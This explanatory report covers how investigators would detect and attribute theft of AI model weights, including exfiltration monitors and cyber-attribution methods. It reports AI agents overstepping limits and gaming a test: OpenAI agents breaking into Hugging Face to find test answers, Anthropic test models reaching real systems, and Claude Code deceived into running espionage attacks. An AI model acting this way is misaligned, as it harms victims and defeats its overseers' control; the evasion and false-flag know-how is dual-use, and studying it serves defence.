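An intruder who controls a server running the model could try to smuggle the weights out in its answers to customers, and ordinary traffic records would show nothing unusual. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed having a separate, trusted server repeat the computation and check whether the answers match. They tested the method on openly available models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, they estimated that an intruder avoiding detection could get out less than 0.5% as much information as without the check. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one, and by then the model might no longer be worth stealing.

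Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in the summary and as 0.01% in the list of contributions. A million checks would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second. The method also flags software bugs, which is useful to the developer but means that an alarm is not necessarily a sign of theft.

False alarms happen because the same model can answer the same question differently on different machines, even with the same random numbers, since tiny rounding differences can change a word. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured this on four models and found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of harmless answers, depending on the model, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every mismatch would be useless.

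Their detector instead adds up evidence over many answers. The score starts at one, rises with unusual mismatches and can fall with ordinary answers, and the detector sounds an alarm if it reaches 200. On harmless traffic, the chance of that happening is at most one in 200, or 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. They allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring normal traffic, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The guarantee holds only while live traffic resembles the harmless traffic used to set up the detector, so a change of software or customers may require a new calibration.

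In simulations with 1,000 streams of 250 answers per model, the detector caught a basic attacker every time, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. A better-informed attacker was harder to catch. At the highest of three leak rates, the detector caught every stream on two models, 1.7% of streams on a third and none on the fourth. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the 2025 method, raising an alarm at the first answer it rated dangerous. It missed the basic attacker and raised an alarm on almost every harmless stream. The comparison is a little unfair because the 2025 work had not specified how to combine its results over time.

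Even with a 1% false-alarm limit, most alarms could be false if theft is rare. Suppose Corvane monitors 1,000 servers with such a detector, and an intruder controls one of them. Corvane could get up to ten false alarms along with the real one, so each alarm might have only a one in eleven chance of indicating a theft. Investigators can still use an alarm to decide which server and dates to check for a matching login or storage record. None of these tests used a frontier model, and neither method can detect someone copying the file directly from storage.

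### Seven suspects

Once investigators are fairly sure that a copy of the weights left the developer's systems, they can list who might have taken it. The suspects include state intelligence services and firms with state ties, such as the contractor in the Corvane example. A rival AI developer would have the staff and hardware to use the weights. Criminals might sell them or demand a ransom, and hobbyists might want to try the model or show off. An employee could have acted alone. An AI agent could also have taken the weights without anyone asking it to, a possibility that would have seemed far-fetched before 2026.

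Some of these suspects overlap, which causes confusion if investigators don't define them. A spy agency can recruit an employee, and a criminal can use an AI agent. The simplest rule is to classify a theft by who wanted it done. A theft by an employee working for a foreign ministry is then a state operation, and "insider acting alone" covers only an employee with no outside sponsor. If someone instructed an AI agent to steal the weights, investigators attribute the theft to that person.

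Investigators should list every possible thief early, before they favour one suspect. The list should also include the possibility that there was no theft, for example because an engineer set up a legitimate backup at another site and forgot to tell anyone.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a method for intelligence analysts called analysis of competing hypotheses. People tend to pick the explanation that seems most likely and then collect evidence that fits it. In Heuer's method, the analyst starts with all the explanations, puts them in a table with the evidence, and considers which explanations each piece of evidence makes less likely. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first, even if another has more evidence for it.

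Suppose six months have passed since the theft and Corvane's investigators have ruled out a forgotten backup. They score each piece of evidence as 0 if it is compatible with a suspect, −1 if it counts somewhat against them and −2 if it counts strongly against them. The scores are judgements, and another analyst might choose differently.

| Evidence | State service | Firm with state ties | Rival developer | Criminals | Hobbyists | Insider alone | AI agent |
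|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief used Ines's valid login | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ines was on a flight on two of the four nights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The thief ignored customers' payment data | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corvane can account for every agent it ran on those nights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Nobody has sold, released or demanded money for the weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
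| **Total** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The stolen login is the most striking clue, but it doesn't help identify the thief because any of the seven suspects could have used it. The flight is only weak evidence against an insider, since a colleague could have borrowed Ines's password. Corvane's records cover only its own agents, so they don't rule out agents that belong to other companies.

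Three suspects are tied at zero, so the table gives no reason to prefer a state to a rival developer. More evidence of the same kind won't help. Investigators need evidence they would expect to see if one of the three did it but not if the others did, such as servers that the thief also used against foreign ministries. The table also depends heavily on its last row, the lack of a ransom demand. That was weak evidence on the day Corvane discovered the theft, eleven days after it happened. Without that row, hobbyists would also be tied for first.

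The method can favor a state as the suspect in a weight theft, because almost any evidence is compatible with a state being the thief. A patient and capable state service can use a stolen login, leave other data alone and say nothing afterwards. Low scores should rule suspects out, but a score of zero is not evidence of guilt. The few controlled experiments with intelligence analysts have found that the method improves accuracy little or not at all, so its main value may be that it makes investigators show their reasoning, which lets others dispute particular scores.

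### The break-in at Hugging Face

The AI company Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July that an intruder had reached some of its internal data and credentials. It wasn't a weight theft, and the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. But investigators solved the case within days, and few people would have listed the true culprit as a suspect.

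Hugging Face knew a lot about how the intrusion was carried out, but not who was behind it. An autonomous AI system had broken in over a weekend, using many short-lived machines and moving its control servers between public services. The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions, some of them decoys, and had used AI to reconstruct the timeline in hours. It had told law enforcement but named no suspect, and it didn't know which model powered the system. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the intrusion as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

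An investigator with only this evidence could reasonably have suspected a state service or a well-organised criminal gang. The intrusion was fast, wide and technically skilled, and the decoys suggest the intruder wanted to mislead. But skill is a weaker clue when an AI agent does the work, because an agent may let someone with little expertise do what once took a team. Hugging Face wrote that such tools lower the cost of a long, multi-stage campaign. RAND's five classes, which rank operations by the people and money they need, would have been a poor guide here.

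The company mentioned two possibilities for the model, a commercial one that somebody had tricked into misbehaving or an openly available one without restrictions. In both cases, a human attacker would have chosen the target. But OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability, with some safeguards turned off. The models had broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. If the list of possible explanations didn't include an AI developer's test getting out of control, scoring the others carefully could not have identified OpenAI.

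The two companies worked it out by sharing what they had found. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates this contact to 16 July. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in.

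According to OpenAI's technical report, that match made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The match wasn't conclusive, because two thieves can find the same leaked password. Hugging Face then said its own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. Three matching details are much harder to explain as coincidence, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

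The server name alone might have misled an investigator. It belonged to OpenAI, a well-known company and Hugging Face customer, so the investigator would naturally have assumed that the intruder had broken into OpenAI too and was using its machine as a relay. Alternatively, the intruder could have planted the name as a false clue.

The investigation took only four days from the disclosure because the responsible party checked its own records and phoned the victim. A state that had stolen weights would do neither, so this case is a bad guide to how quickly investigators would identify a foreign thief. It does suggest that a developer whose weights are stolen can easily ask other AI companies whether any of their agents were running on the dates of the theft, and check its own agents.

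The answers would be only as reliable as the companies' records. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its past security tests and found that some of its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a later search of about 481 million transcripts identified four tests in which models had reached the open internet, all built by the same partner. Anthropic might never have found these incidents if it had deleted the transcripts.

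Investigators identified the right organisation within a week but were still wrong about the number of attackers by a factor of hundreds. Earlier accounts had assumed one or two agents. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, later found that roughly 700 had taken part. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that METR and Redwood Research, which did the review together, examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request. For anything before that, including alerts in June, the public mostly has OpenAI's own account.

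### The Discord group and Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release and gave only to selected companies. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) recounts that two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private channel on the chat service Discord had been using it. They got in on the day of the announcement. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that they used the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, along with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training company. They guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models.

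An investigator would first have had to ask whether the group had the weights. Nothing in the reports suggests that it did, and people who had copied the weights would not have needed Anthropic's web address or a contractor's login. According to The Next Web, the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. These show only that its members could use the model, which makes this a case of unauthorised access.

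The evidence of who did it was unusually good. The channel existed to gather information about unreleased models, and its members used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. They also gave a journalist a demo, which a spy or a criminal would be very unlikely to do. On the list of seven suspects, they were hobbyists with help from an insider. As with Ines's login, the logs alone could not have shown whether the contractor had used, shared or lost the credentials.

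CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic had not detected any breach beyond the outside vendor's environment. That was reassuring but preliminary, because the company had confirmed its investigation only a day after Bloomberg's story. The group also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models, and an investigator would have needed to check that claim against both the company's records and the vendor's.

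David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, went much further. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that if a random group on Discord had got access, then "it's already been breached by China". He had a point about the weak protection, since thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access, and if amateurs could get in, a state service could too. But the Discord group would have got in whether or not China had, so its access is only evidence that China had the opportunity. To test Lindner's claim, Anthropic and its vendor would have to look for other accounts that had opened the model's address since the announcement and trace the people behind them.

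## Reading the intrusion evidence

Corvane's investigators still have three suspects: a state service, a firm with state ties and a rival developer. No evidence counts against any of them. To tell them apart, the investigators need to connect the theft to other intrusions. One break-in rarely reveals much about who carried it out, but a group that has broken into fifty networks has shown what it is after and how it works. Analysts link intrusions through shared servers and domains, malware, tradecraft (an intruder's habitual methods), working hours, language and choice of victims.

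### What each kind of trace is worth

Infrastructure overlap means that two intrusions share servers, domains, accounts or certificates. Analysts find it in victims' network logs and in commercial internet archives, which record the address each domain name pointed to on a given day and the certificate each server presented. An overlap may mean that the same people ran both operations, or only that two groups rented from the same hosting company. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, rates an IP address as "doubtfully true" evidence by default, because one address can host many unrelated services and quickly change hands. It gives more weight to domains, which take more planning and tend to be kept longer by intruders. For a few dollars a month, a forger can rent a server from a hosting company that another group favours, but using a server the other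 group controls is much harder because the forger has to break into it.

Shared networks of rented accounts can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes two pools of fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba used to access Anthropic's model Claude. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An analyst who assumed that each pool served one company would have mistaken requests from three companies for requests from one.

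Contractors cause a similar problem. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domains of a scanning platform and a relay network built by a Chinese contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY. According to *Dark models*, an opinion article (Lee, 2026), the group worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included both the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. Traffic through that relay would have connected an intrusion to the contractor without showing which client had asked for it.

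Malware often contains traces of its development, such as the date its author compiled it (turned the source code into a working program), the name of a folder on the author's computer, or reused code. Analysts collect samples from victims' disks and shared databases. Unit 42 used such traces to tie a malware family called Bookworm to Stately Taurus, a Chinese espionage group. Samples of Bookworm and of ToneShell, a tool that Unit 42 has seen only Stately Taurus use, contained the same folder path, under a user named "hack", and had compilation dates eight weeks apart.

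An oddly named folder that appears in the file paths of two malware samples suggests that they share a developer. But anyone with a suitable editor can change a path or a date in minutes, so these traces are good evidence only if the author had no reason to expect a close look. Imitating the code itself takes longer and requires a sample to copy. Even genuine similarities can mislead, because groups buy, steal and share tools. This is one reason Kaspersky could not say whether the makers of Sunburst had also written Kazuar.

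Tradecraft covers what intruders do once they are inside, such as the commands they type, where they hide files and how they clean up. Analysts reconstruct it from logs on the victim's machines. Unit 42 gives very little weight to widely used techniques such as phishing and looks for details like an unusual tool setting or a repeated typing error. In the Bookworm case, it gave extra weight to a web address that imitated Windows Update but misspelled it. A forger can easily plant one misspelling but would struggle to suppress all his own habits for weeks. Habits also spread without intent to deceive, when hackers change employers or copy what security companies publish.

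Investigators can infer a thief's working hours from the timestamps of commands and the dates when malware was compiled. In 2014 FireEye reported that Russian hackers it called APT28 had compiled more than 96% of their malware between Monday and Friday, and more than 89% between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. in a time zone that then included Moscow. The pattern was persuasive because it covered several years. Corvane has evidence from only four nights. If its offices are in California, midnight to 5 a.m. in summer is 10 a.m. to 3 p.m. in Moscow, but a thief from anywhere might prefer to work while Corvane's staff are asleep. Timestamps are also easy to fake, since a thief can schedule commands in advance or reset a computer's clock. Keyboard settings and foreign words in the code are just as easy to change.

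The choice of victims is the hardest evidence to fake, because the forger has to break into places he doesn't care about. Analysts need to look at many victims to see a pattern. The theft of model weights alone does little to identify the thief, since a spy agency, a rival developer and a thief for hire would all want the same file. Analysts learn more from what else the intruders went after. For example, Anthropic found that one group had targeted Ukrainian ministries, stolen the mailboxes of two makers of drone components and spent days taking apart a drone's vision system. A rival AI developer would have little use for any of that.

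### From one shared address to a merge

Corvane hires an incident-response firm, whose analysts put everything directly linked to the theft into one activity cluster. The cluster contains the Rotterdam server, the hijacked router in São Paulo, the commands typed under Ines's login and a small program the thief left behind. Mandiant would label such a cluster "UNC", for uncategorised. Unit 42 usually wants at least two related events before it creates a cluster, and it adds a tag for the suspected motive, such as STA for state-sponsored or UNK for unknown. Neither company needs to know at this stage who is behind the activity.

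The analysts then search the firm's records for the Rotterdam address and find that computers at a foreign ministry, another client, had contacted it seven weeks before the theft. The ministry's break-in already has its own cluster. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* calls a link this weak a "Possible Association", which means low confidence and can rest on a single overlap. "Mandiant Suspected" means moderate or high confidence, and only "Mandiant Confirmed" means that Google is fully confident of the link.

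The analysts test the link by looking for innocent explanations. They first check whether the address passed from one customer to another. Archived domain records show no other site there during the seven weeks, and the hosting company tells the Dutch police that one customer rented the server throughout. If an unrelated business had used the address in between, the analysts would have dropped the link.

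The server's certificate gives the analysts a better lead. Archives show that four other servers presented the same certificate, and the malware at the ministry had contacted two of them. Anyone can copy a certificate, but a server needs the matching private key to complete an encrypted connection with it, so the people who set up these servers probably shared a key. A shared key would mean little if it came with a popular hacking tool, as some keys do, but the analysts find the certificate on no other servers.

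Next they compare the programs. The program at Corvane split the weight file into pieces and encrypted them before sending them out, and the one at the ministry did the same with documents. Both use the same home-made encryption routine, with the same mistake in it. At this point Google would probably raise the link to "Mandiant Suspected", but the evidence still fits two separate groups that buy their servers and tools from one supplier.

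The analysts therefore need evidence about the operators. The Dutch police obtain a copy of one of the control servers, and its logs show that during a single login session somebody sent a command to the ministry's network and, 90 seconds later, another to Corvane's. Two customers of the same supplier would not normally share a session. The analysts have a good case for merging the clusters unless they find contrary evidence, such as the two operators being active in different places at the same time.

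Merging the Corvane theft with the ministry break-in changes the list of suspects. A rival developer has little use for a ministry's documents, so it becomes a less likely thief. It could still be a customer, because a contractor could have robbed the ministry for its own government and Corvane for a private client. If the ministry cluster already belongs to a named group that governments link to an intelligence service, the merge links the Corvane theft to that service too, and any mistake analysts made in the original link carries over.

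Naming a new group takes longer than merging a cluster into an existing one. Unit 42 normally observes activity for at least six months before it promotes a cluster to a "temporary threat group". Before giving the group a permanent name, it wants several pieces of evidence each on the attacker, its tools, its infrastructure and its victims, and a review board checks the findings. According to the security company Anvilogic, Unit 42 introduced one cluster in June 2023 and promoted it in May 2024. Unit 42 formally named the group Phantom Taurus in 2025. A government whose leading AI developer had its weights stolen would not want to wait two years, but Unit 42 allows faster promotion when a major incident yields an unusual amount of data.

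Unit 42 also scores its evidence. It grades each item with a letter for the reliability of the source, from A to F, and a number for the credibility of the information, from 1 (confirmed) to 6 (impossible to judge). It gave these grades in the Bookworm case:

| Evidence linking Bookworm to Stately Taurus | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same folder path in Bookworm and ToneShell | A2 | Unusual, and the compilation dates were close |
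| Two IP addresses that served both tools | A4 | Addresses change hands quickly |
| Misspelled imitation of a Windows Update address | C3 | The link came from other researchers' reports |
| Same method of disguising code as identification strings | A5 | The method's source code is public |
| Use of Impacket, a hacking toolkit | A5 | Anyone can download it |

A formula turned the grades into a total of 58.4, and Unit 42 counts anything above 32 as high confidence. The formula is proprietary, so outsiders can't check the total or see how much each item added. The grades also mix how likely a piece of information is to be true with how much it helps identify the intruders. Officially, a 5 means that the information is improbable. Nobody doubts that the intruders used Impacket, but Unit 42 gives it a 5 because the fact hardly narrows down who they were. A reader who takes the 5 literally would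 think that Unit 42 doubts they used it.

Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025) point out that each vendor has its own way of attributing attacks and its own catalogue of names. Names can also change within a company. In July 2026 Google renamed dozens of groups to combine two of its internal systems, so APT29 became ICE RELIC. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns in *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) that exact comparisons between companies' groups are rarely possible, because no two organisations see the same activity. Collier and Ronis write in *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (2023) that the name "Winnti" lost much of its meaning because companies with inconsistent methods kept attaching it to doubtful clusters. If two companies both blamed "Winnti" for a weight theft, they might mean different people.

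### How a computer searches for similar clusters

The overlap in the Corvane case depended on somebody searching for the right address. A large company has too many clusters for analysts to compare every pair. FireEye had about 50 named groups and thousands of uncategorised clusters when Berninger (2019), in *Going ATOMIC*, described how it automated the search. The method came from software that groups similar documents. It treats each cluster as a document, divides it into topics such as malware and infrastructure, and gives each item within a topic a weight:

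weight = (share of the cluster's entries in that topic) × ln(number of clusters ÷ number of clusters with the item)

Suppose the firm that Corvane hired has 1,000 clusters. Phishing appears in 900 of them, so its second factor is ln(1,000/900), or about 0.1. The program with the faulty encryption routine appears in two, so its second factor is ln(500), or about 6.2. Sharing that program therefore counts about 59 times as much as sharing phishing if both make up the same proportion of the entries.

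The software then calculates how closely the two lists of weights point in the same direction, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical proportions. Suppose a quarter of the Corvane cluster's malware entries are the rare program and the rest are a common tool that half of all clusters use. At the ministry, the rare program makes up a tenth of the entries, the common tool half, and a third tool, which 100 clusters use, the rest. The similarity is 0.60, but it would have been 0.30 if the thief at Corvane had used only the common tool. Because the calculation compares proportions, a small new cluster can match a group that has years of records.

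FireEye's analysts could not agree on how much weight to give each topic. They made thousands of artificial clusters by sampling the records of well-known groups, labelled two samples from the same group as a match, and used these labels to learn the topic weights. This is a sensible way round a shortage of real examples, but if analysts had wrongly combined two groups, the software would learn to repeat the mistake. Berninger presented the scores as leads for analysts, who still decided whether to merge clusters.

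Someone trying to frame another group would also aim for a high score, and would plant that group's rarest tool because it raises the score most.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The official website went down, Wi-Fi failed and some spectators could not print their tickets. Security researchers called the malware Olympic Destroyer. Some found similarities to code from Chinese groups and others to code from Lazarus, a North Korean group, while Cisco's researchers noted techniques that the Russian malware NotPetya had also used.

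The most convincing clue pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's software for building programs adds a block of data called a Rich header, which records the versions of the tools used. One of Olympic Destroyer's data-wiping programs had the same Rich header as an older wiper that Lazarus had used. Kaspersky's analysts then found that the header listed tools from the late 1990s, but the rest of the program contained material from a much later version of Microsoft's software. Somebody had evidently copied the header from the Lazarus wiper.

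Proving that the North Korean clue was fake didn't show who had planted it. To find out, Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, started with a malicious Word document that attackers had used against the Olympics and found others made with the same public tool, some of them aimed at Ukrainian targets. He then traced the servers behind the documents, and the domains that had pointed to them, until he reached a domain in an FBI warning about intrusions into American state election systems in 2016. That connected the attack to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

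In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six GRU officers with a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer, and alleged that they had imitated Lazarus code. American intelligence officials had already told the *Washington Post*, about two weeks after the attack, that the GRU was responsible and that the hackers had also used North Korean IP addresses.

The GRU had faked traces that were easy to fake, in a program that it knew researchers would study. A connection to infrastructure from two years earlier, which the GRU could no longer change, exposed it. An investigator who suspects a false flag should therefore look for the group's older and less conspicuous operations, where its members had less reason to disguise themselves, and check whether the incriminating traces are consistent with one another.

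Olympic Destroyer can't show how often false flags succeed, because analysts only know about the ones that failed. A successful one would be recorded as someone else's attack.

### Turla's use of Iranian tools

Turla, the Russian group that analysts associate with Kazuar, deceived investigators without forging anything. In October 2019 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the NSA reported that Turla had taken over Iranian hackers' tools and servers. The British agency had described two of the tools, Neuron and Nautilus, as Turla's in 2017, but now judged that they were very likely Iranian.

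The agencies worked this out partly from the order of events. On some victims' computers, someone had installed the tool from an address associated with the Iranian group, and servers associated with Turla had connected to it later. Turla had also scanned networks in at least 35 countries for a back door that the Iranians had planted. The Iranians would have known where they had put it, so the scanning suggested an outsider who had copied their tools but lacked a full list of their victims. Turla had also broken into the Iranian group's systems and taken files, including records of its operators' keystrokes. The agencies concluded that the Iranians almost certainly didn't know what Turla was doing.

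An investigator who saw only one victim could have found genuine Iranian malware, perhaps controlled from a genuine Iranian server, with no inconsistent header to reveal the deception. The merge in the Corvane case has the same weakness, because a thief who had hijacked the control server could have used it to send commands to both the ministry and Corvane. To rule this out, the analysts would have to check the server's whole history for signs of a second party, such as a change in how the operator logged in or a search through folders the owner would already have known.

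Framing another hacking group by hijacking its operations is harder than forging a header, because the thief has to break into a capable group and stay hidden from it. Frontier weights could be worth that effort. The victim's logs can then look like entirely convincing evidence against the hijacked group, and an intelligence service already watching that group may be the only one able to see the intruder.

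### The GTG-1002 dispute

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) introduced a new kind of evidence by describing how intruders had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the attacks and confirmed a handful of break-ins. The intruders had persuaded the model that they worked for security companies doing authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps.

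Anthropic identified the attackers as a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. According to The Stack, Anthropic claimed "high confidence" in this attribution. In its full report, Anthropic described the attack in detail but gave no basis for the attribution. It didn't say whether it had relied on IP addresses, payment details, working hours, the choice of targets or information from a government.

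Critics focused on the lack of indicators of compromise, meaning the addresses, file fingerprints and similar data that let other defenders look for the same intruder. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report left little room for outside checking, as CyberScoop reported, and said the techniques were all off-the-shelf. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and received no answer, according to the news site's article in the AI Incident Database.

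Anthropic's decision not to publish file fingerprints is partly defensible, because the intruders relied overwhelmingly on public hacking tools, whose fingerprints would match many innocent security tests. But Anthropic could presumably have published the addresses from which the intruders connected, or at least described the kinds of evidence it had. Without that information, outsiders had to take the word of a company that benefits when people think its model is capable. They could reasonably accept that somebody had misused Claude in the way Anthropic described, because Anthropic's own records would show that directly, but the claim about the Chinese state needed evidence from elsewhere.

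Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to its critics, but its September 2026 report included indicators of compromise. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, wrote that security experts had largely applauded that report. Its main espionage case also has some outside support. Anthropic judged that the group it calls GTG-20006 was consistent with Midnight Blizzard, another name for APT29, and cited public reporting that linked the two. Microsoft had separately described the same method of attacking hotel guests through hotel Wi-Fi. Other companies can compare these details with their own records, which they could not do for GTG-1002.

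### What AI agents erase

AI agents can remove or blur most of the traces that analysts have used to recognise intruders. GTG-20006 had agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they no longer did. Two samples from the same group may then share little code. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes HONESTCUE, malware that uses Google's Gemini model to write its second stage and runs the result in memory, leaving no file on the victim's disk for an analyst to collect.

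Working hours would reveal little about GTG-10007, Anthropic's name for a group of Chinese-speaking operators, because the group ran 13 collection agents on a schedule without supervision. Language also becomes a weaker clue, since a model can write fluent phishing emails in the target's language. Tradecraft may reflect the software instead of the person using it. Unrelated groups have used PentAGI, a public framework for automated hacking, so their intrusions could resemble each other more than they resemble either group's earlier work. A similarity search would give the shared traits little weight once they appeared in many clusters, but they might produce false matches before then.

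The Hugging Face break-in suggested that skill is a weak clue when agents do the work, and Anthropic's cases suggest the same. Among 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, high-risk users differed from the rest more in how well they coordinated AI agents than in technical skill.

The choice of victims may be the most durable evidence of who is behind an intrusion, because people still made that choice in Anthropic's cases. Infrastructure also remains useful to some extent because somebody has to pay for servers, although GTG-20006 had agents register domains and set up disposable machines. But if agents can carry out each break-in with little effort, attackers can easily add decoy victims. A group that wanted to look like criminals could order its agents to raid fifty online shops before breaking into an AI developer, and an analyst relying on the list of victims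 would have to work out which ones mattered.

### What AI providers can see

An intruder who uses a commercial AI model leaves a record on the provider's computers that can include their instructions, uploaded files, results and account details. Traditional investigators rarely get comparable evidence unless they seize the attacker's machine. The provider may also see an operation during preparation, before there is a victim to report it. Anthropic scores suspicious accounts partly on how clearly they reveal intent and how they try to avoid detection.

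The GTG-10007 case shows how much such records can reveal about operators. Anthropic placed the operators in Changsha, in China's Hunan province, and identified two of them as undergraduates at a university there. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. An analyst would be very unlikely to learn any of this from a victim's logs.

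The group scanned foreign government networks and collected material that matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence. But Anthropic found that the operators did all their hands-on work on victims inside China, which is hard to explain if they were simply students spying for the state. They may have been working for a contractor, practising, or doing several things at once. Anthropic had unusually good evidence about the people involved, but could establish much less about who, if anyone, had given them orders.

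AI agents also leave a new kind of evidence of tradecraft in these records. Operators write instruction files for their agents and save notes between sessions, including target lists and stolen passwords. In the influence campaigns that Anthropic investigated, operators reused such files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. A distinctive instruction file could link two intrusions, as a folder path in malware can, and the AI provider might be the only one with a copy. Other providers could search their own logs for the file if the companies agreed to share it.

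But account records can point to the wrong person. Anthropic found a French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations for a month using other people's stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service. His traffic was mixed in with the owners' traffic. An investigator who relied on the account alone would have blamed the owner of a stolen key for the attacks.

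Resale can cause the same mistake. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude through fraudulent accounts. Some of the requests from DeepSeek came from an IT operator handling data from a Russian government agency associated with the Ministry of Defence. Anthropic's logs therefore contained Russian government data sent through a Chinese company's accounts, although the operator had never chosen to use Claude. If one of these customers had been breaking into an AI developer, investigators who traced the accounts would have suspected someone in China.

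A provider's records also cover only the models it runs. Lee describes an AI-driven attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, in which intruders took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli security company that investigated the attack, could not determine which model the intruders had used. Lee adds that Chinese developers don't publish reports on the criminal misuse of their models. Even if they did, an intruder who runs an openly available model on his own hardware leaves no records with any developer.

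A state planning to steal weights has good reason to use an AI model it runs itself for the intrusion, since the provider of a hosted model may be the intended victim and would have logs of the state's activity. If the first theft succeeds, the state can use the stolen frontier model in the next one.

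## Investigating insiders

An insider is a person with legitimate access who takes material or helps others take it. Investigators can sometimes name an insider within days, because the person has a manager, an entry badge and a bank account, whereas they may know an intruder abroad only by a nickname and a rented server for years. But identifying the insider may tell them little about whether a state was involved. An engineer who copies a file for a foreign ministry leaves the same log entries as one who copies it to impress a future employer. Investigators also need to know what the engineer intended and whom he had agreed to help, and most evidence of that is in private messages and bank records.

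The best-documented insider cases at American AI developers involve Linwei Ding at Google and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI. Prosecutors have not accused either man of taking model weights, but in both cases they identified a suspect long before they could say whether a government was involved.

### Narrowing the list

Suppose the Corvane theft had happened differently, and the logs showed someone copying the weight file to a portable drive in the office at nine one evening. Corvane has 1,200 employees, and 60 of them have permission to read the file. Another eight administrators could have given themselves permission, so 68 employees could have copied it. Investigators also need to consider contractors and the cloud provider's technicians, who aren't on a staff list.

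Most of the 60 read the file every week, so reading it is not suspicious in itself. Investigators look for behaviour that a person's job doesn't explain, such as a tester opening the file itself that evening after only ever using the model through its normal interface. Door records might put nine of the 68 in the building at nine o'clock, and cameras might show two of those nine on the right floor. Each step can wrongly eliminate the thief. For example, a door record shows only where a badge was, and a colleague may have been carrying it.

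Corvane can usually search the laptops and accounts it provides, because employment contracts tend to allow it. The FBI needs a warrant to search a suspect's home, phone and private cloud storage. If agents find the weights on a drive in a suspect's home, they know who took them but may not be able to tell whether anyone else has a copy.

Evidence linking a suspect to a state is more likely to come from their travel, money and contacts. Payments are the most useful evidence because they are hard to explain away. At Twitter, Ahmad Abouammo passed confidential user information to a Saudi official named Binasaker. According to *USA v. Abouammo* (2025), Abouammo received a lavish wristwatch and hundreds of thousands of dollars in return. An appeals court held that the jury had enough evidence to find that he acted at the behest of a foreign government. Without such payments, investigators are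 left with foreign trips, calls to relatives and job offers, which are normal for engineers at an AI company.

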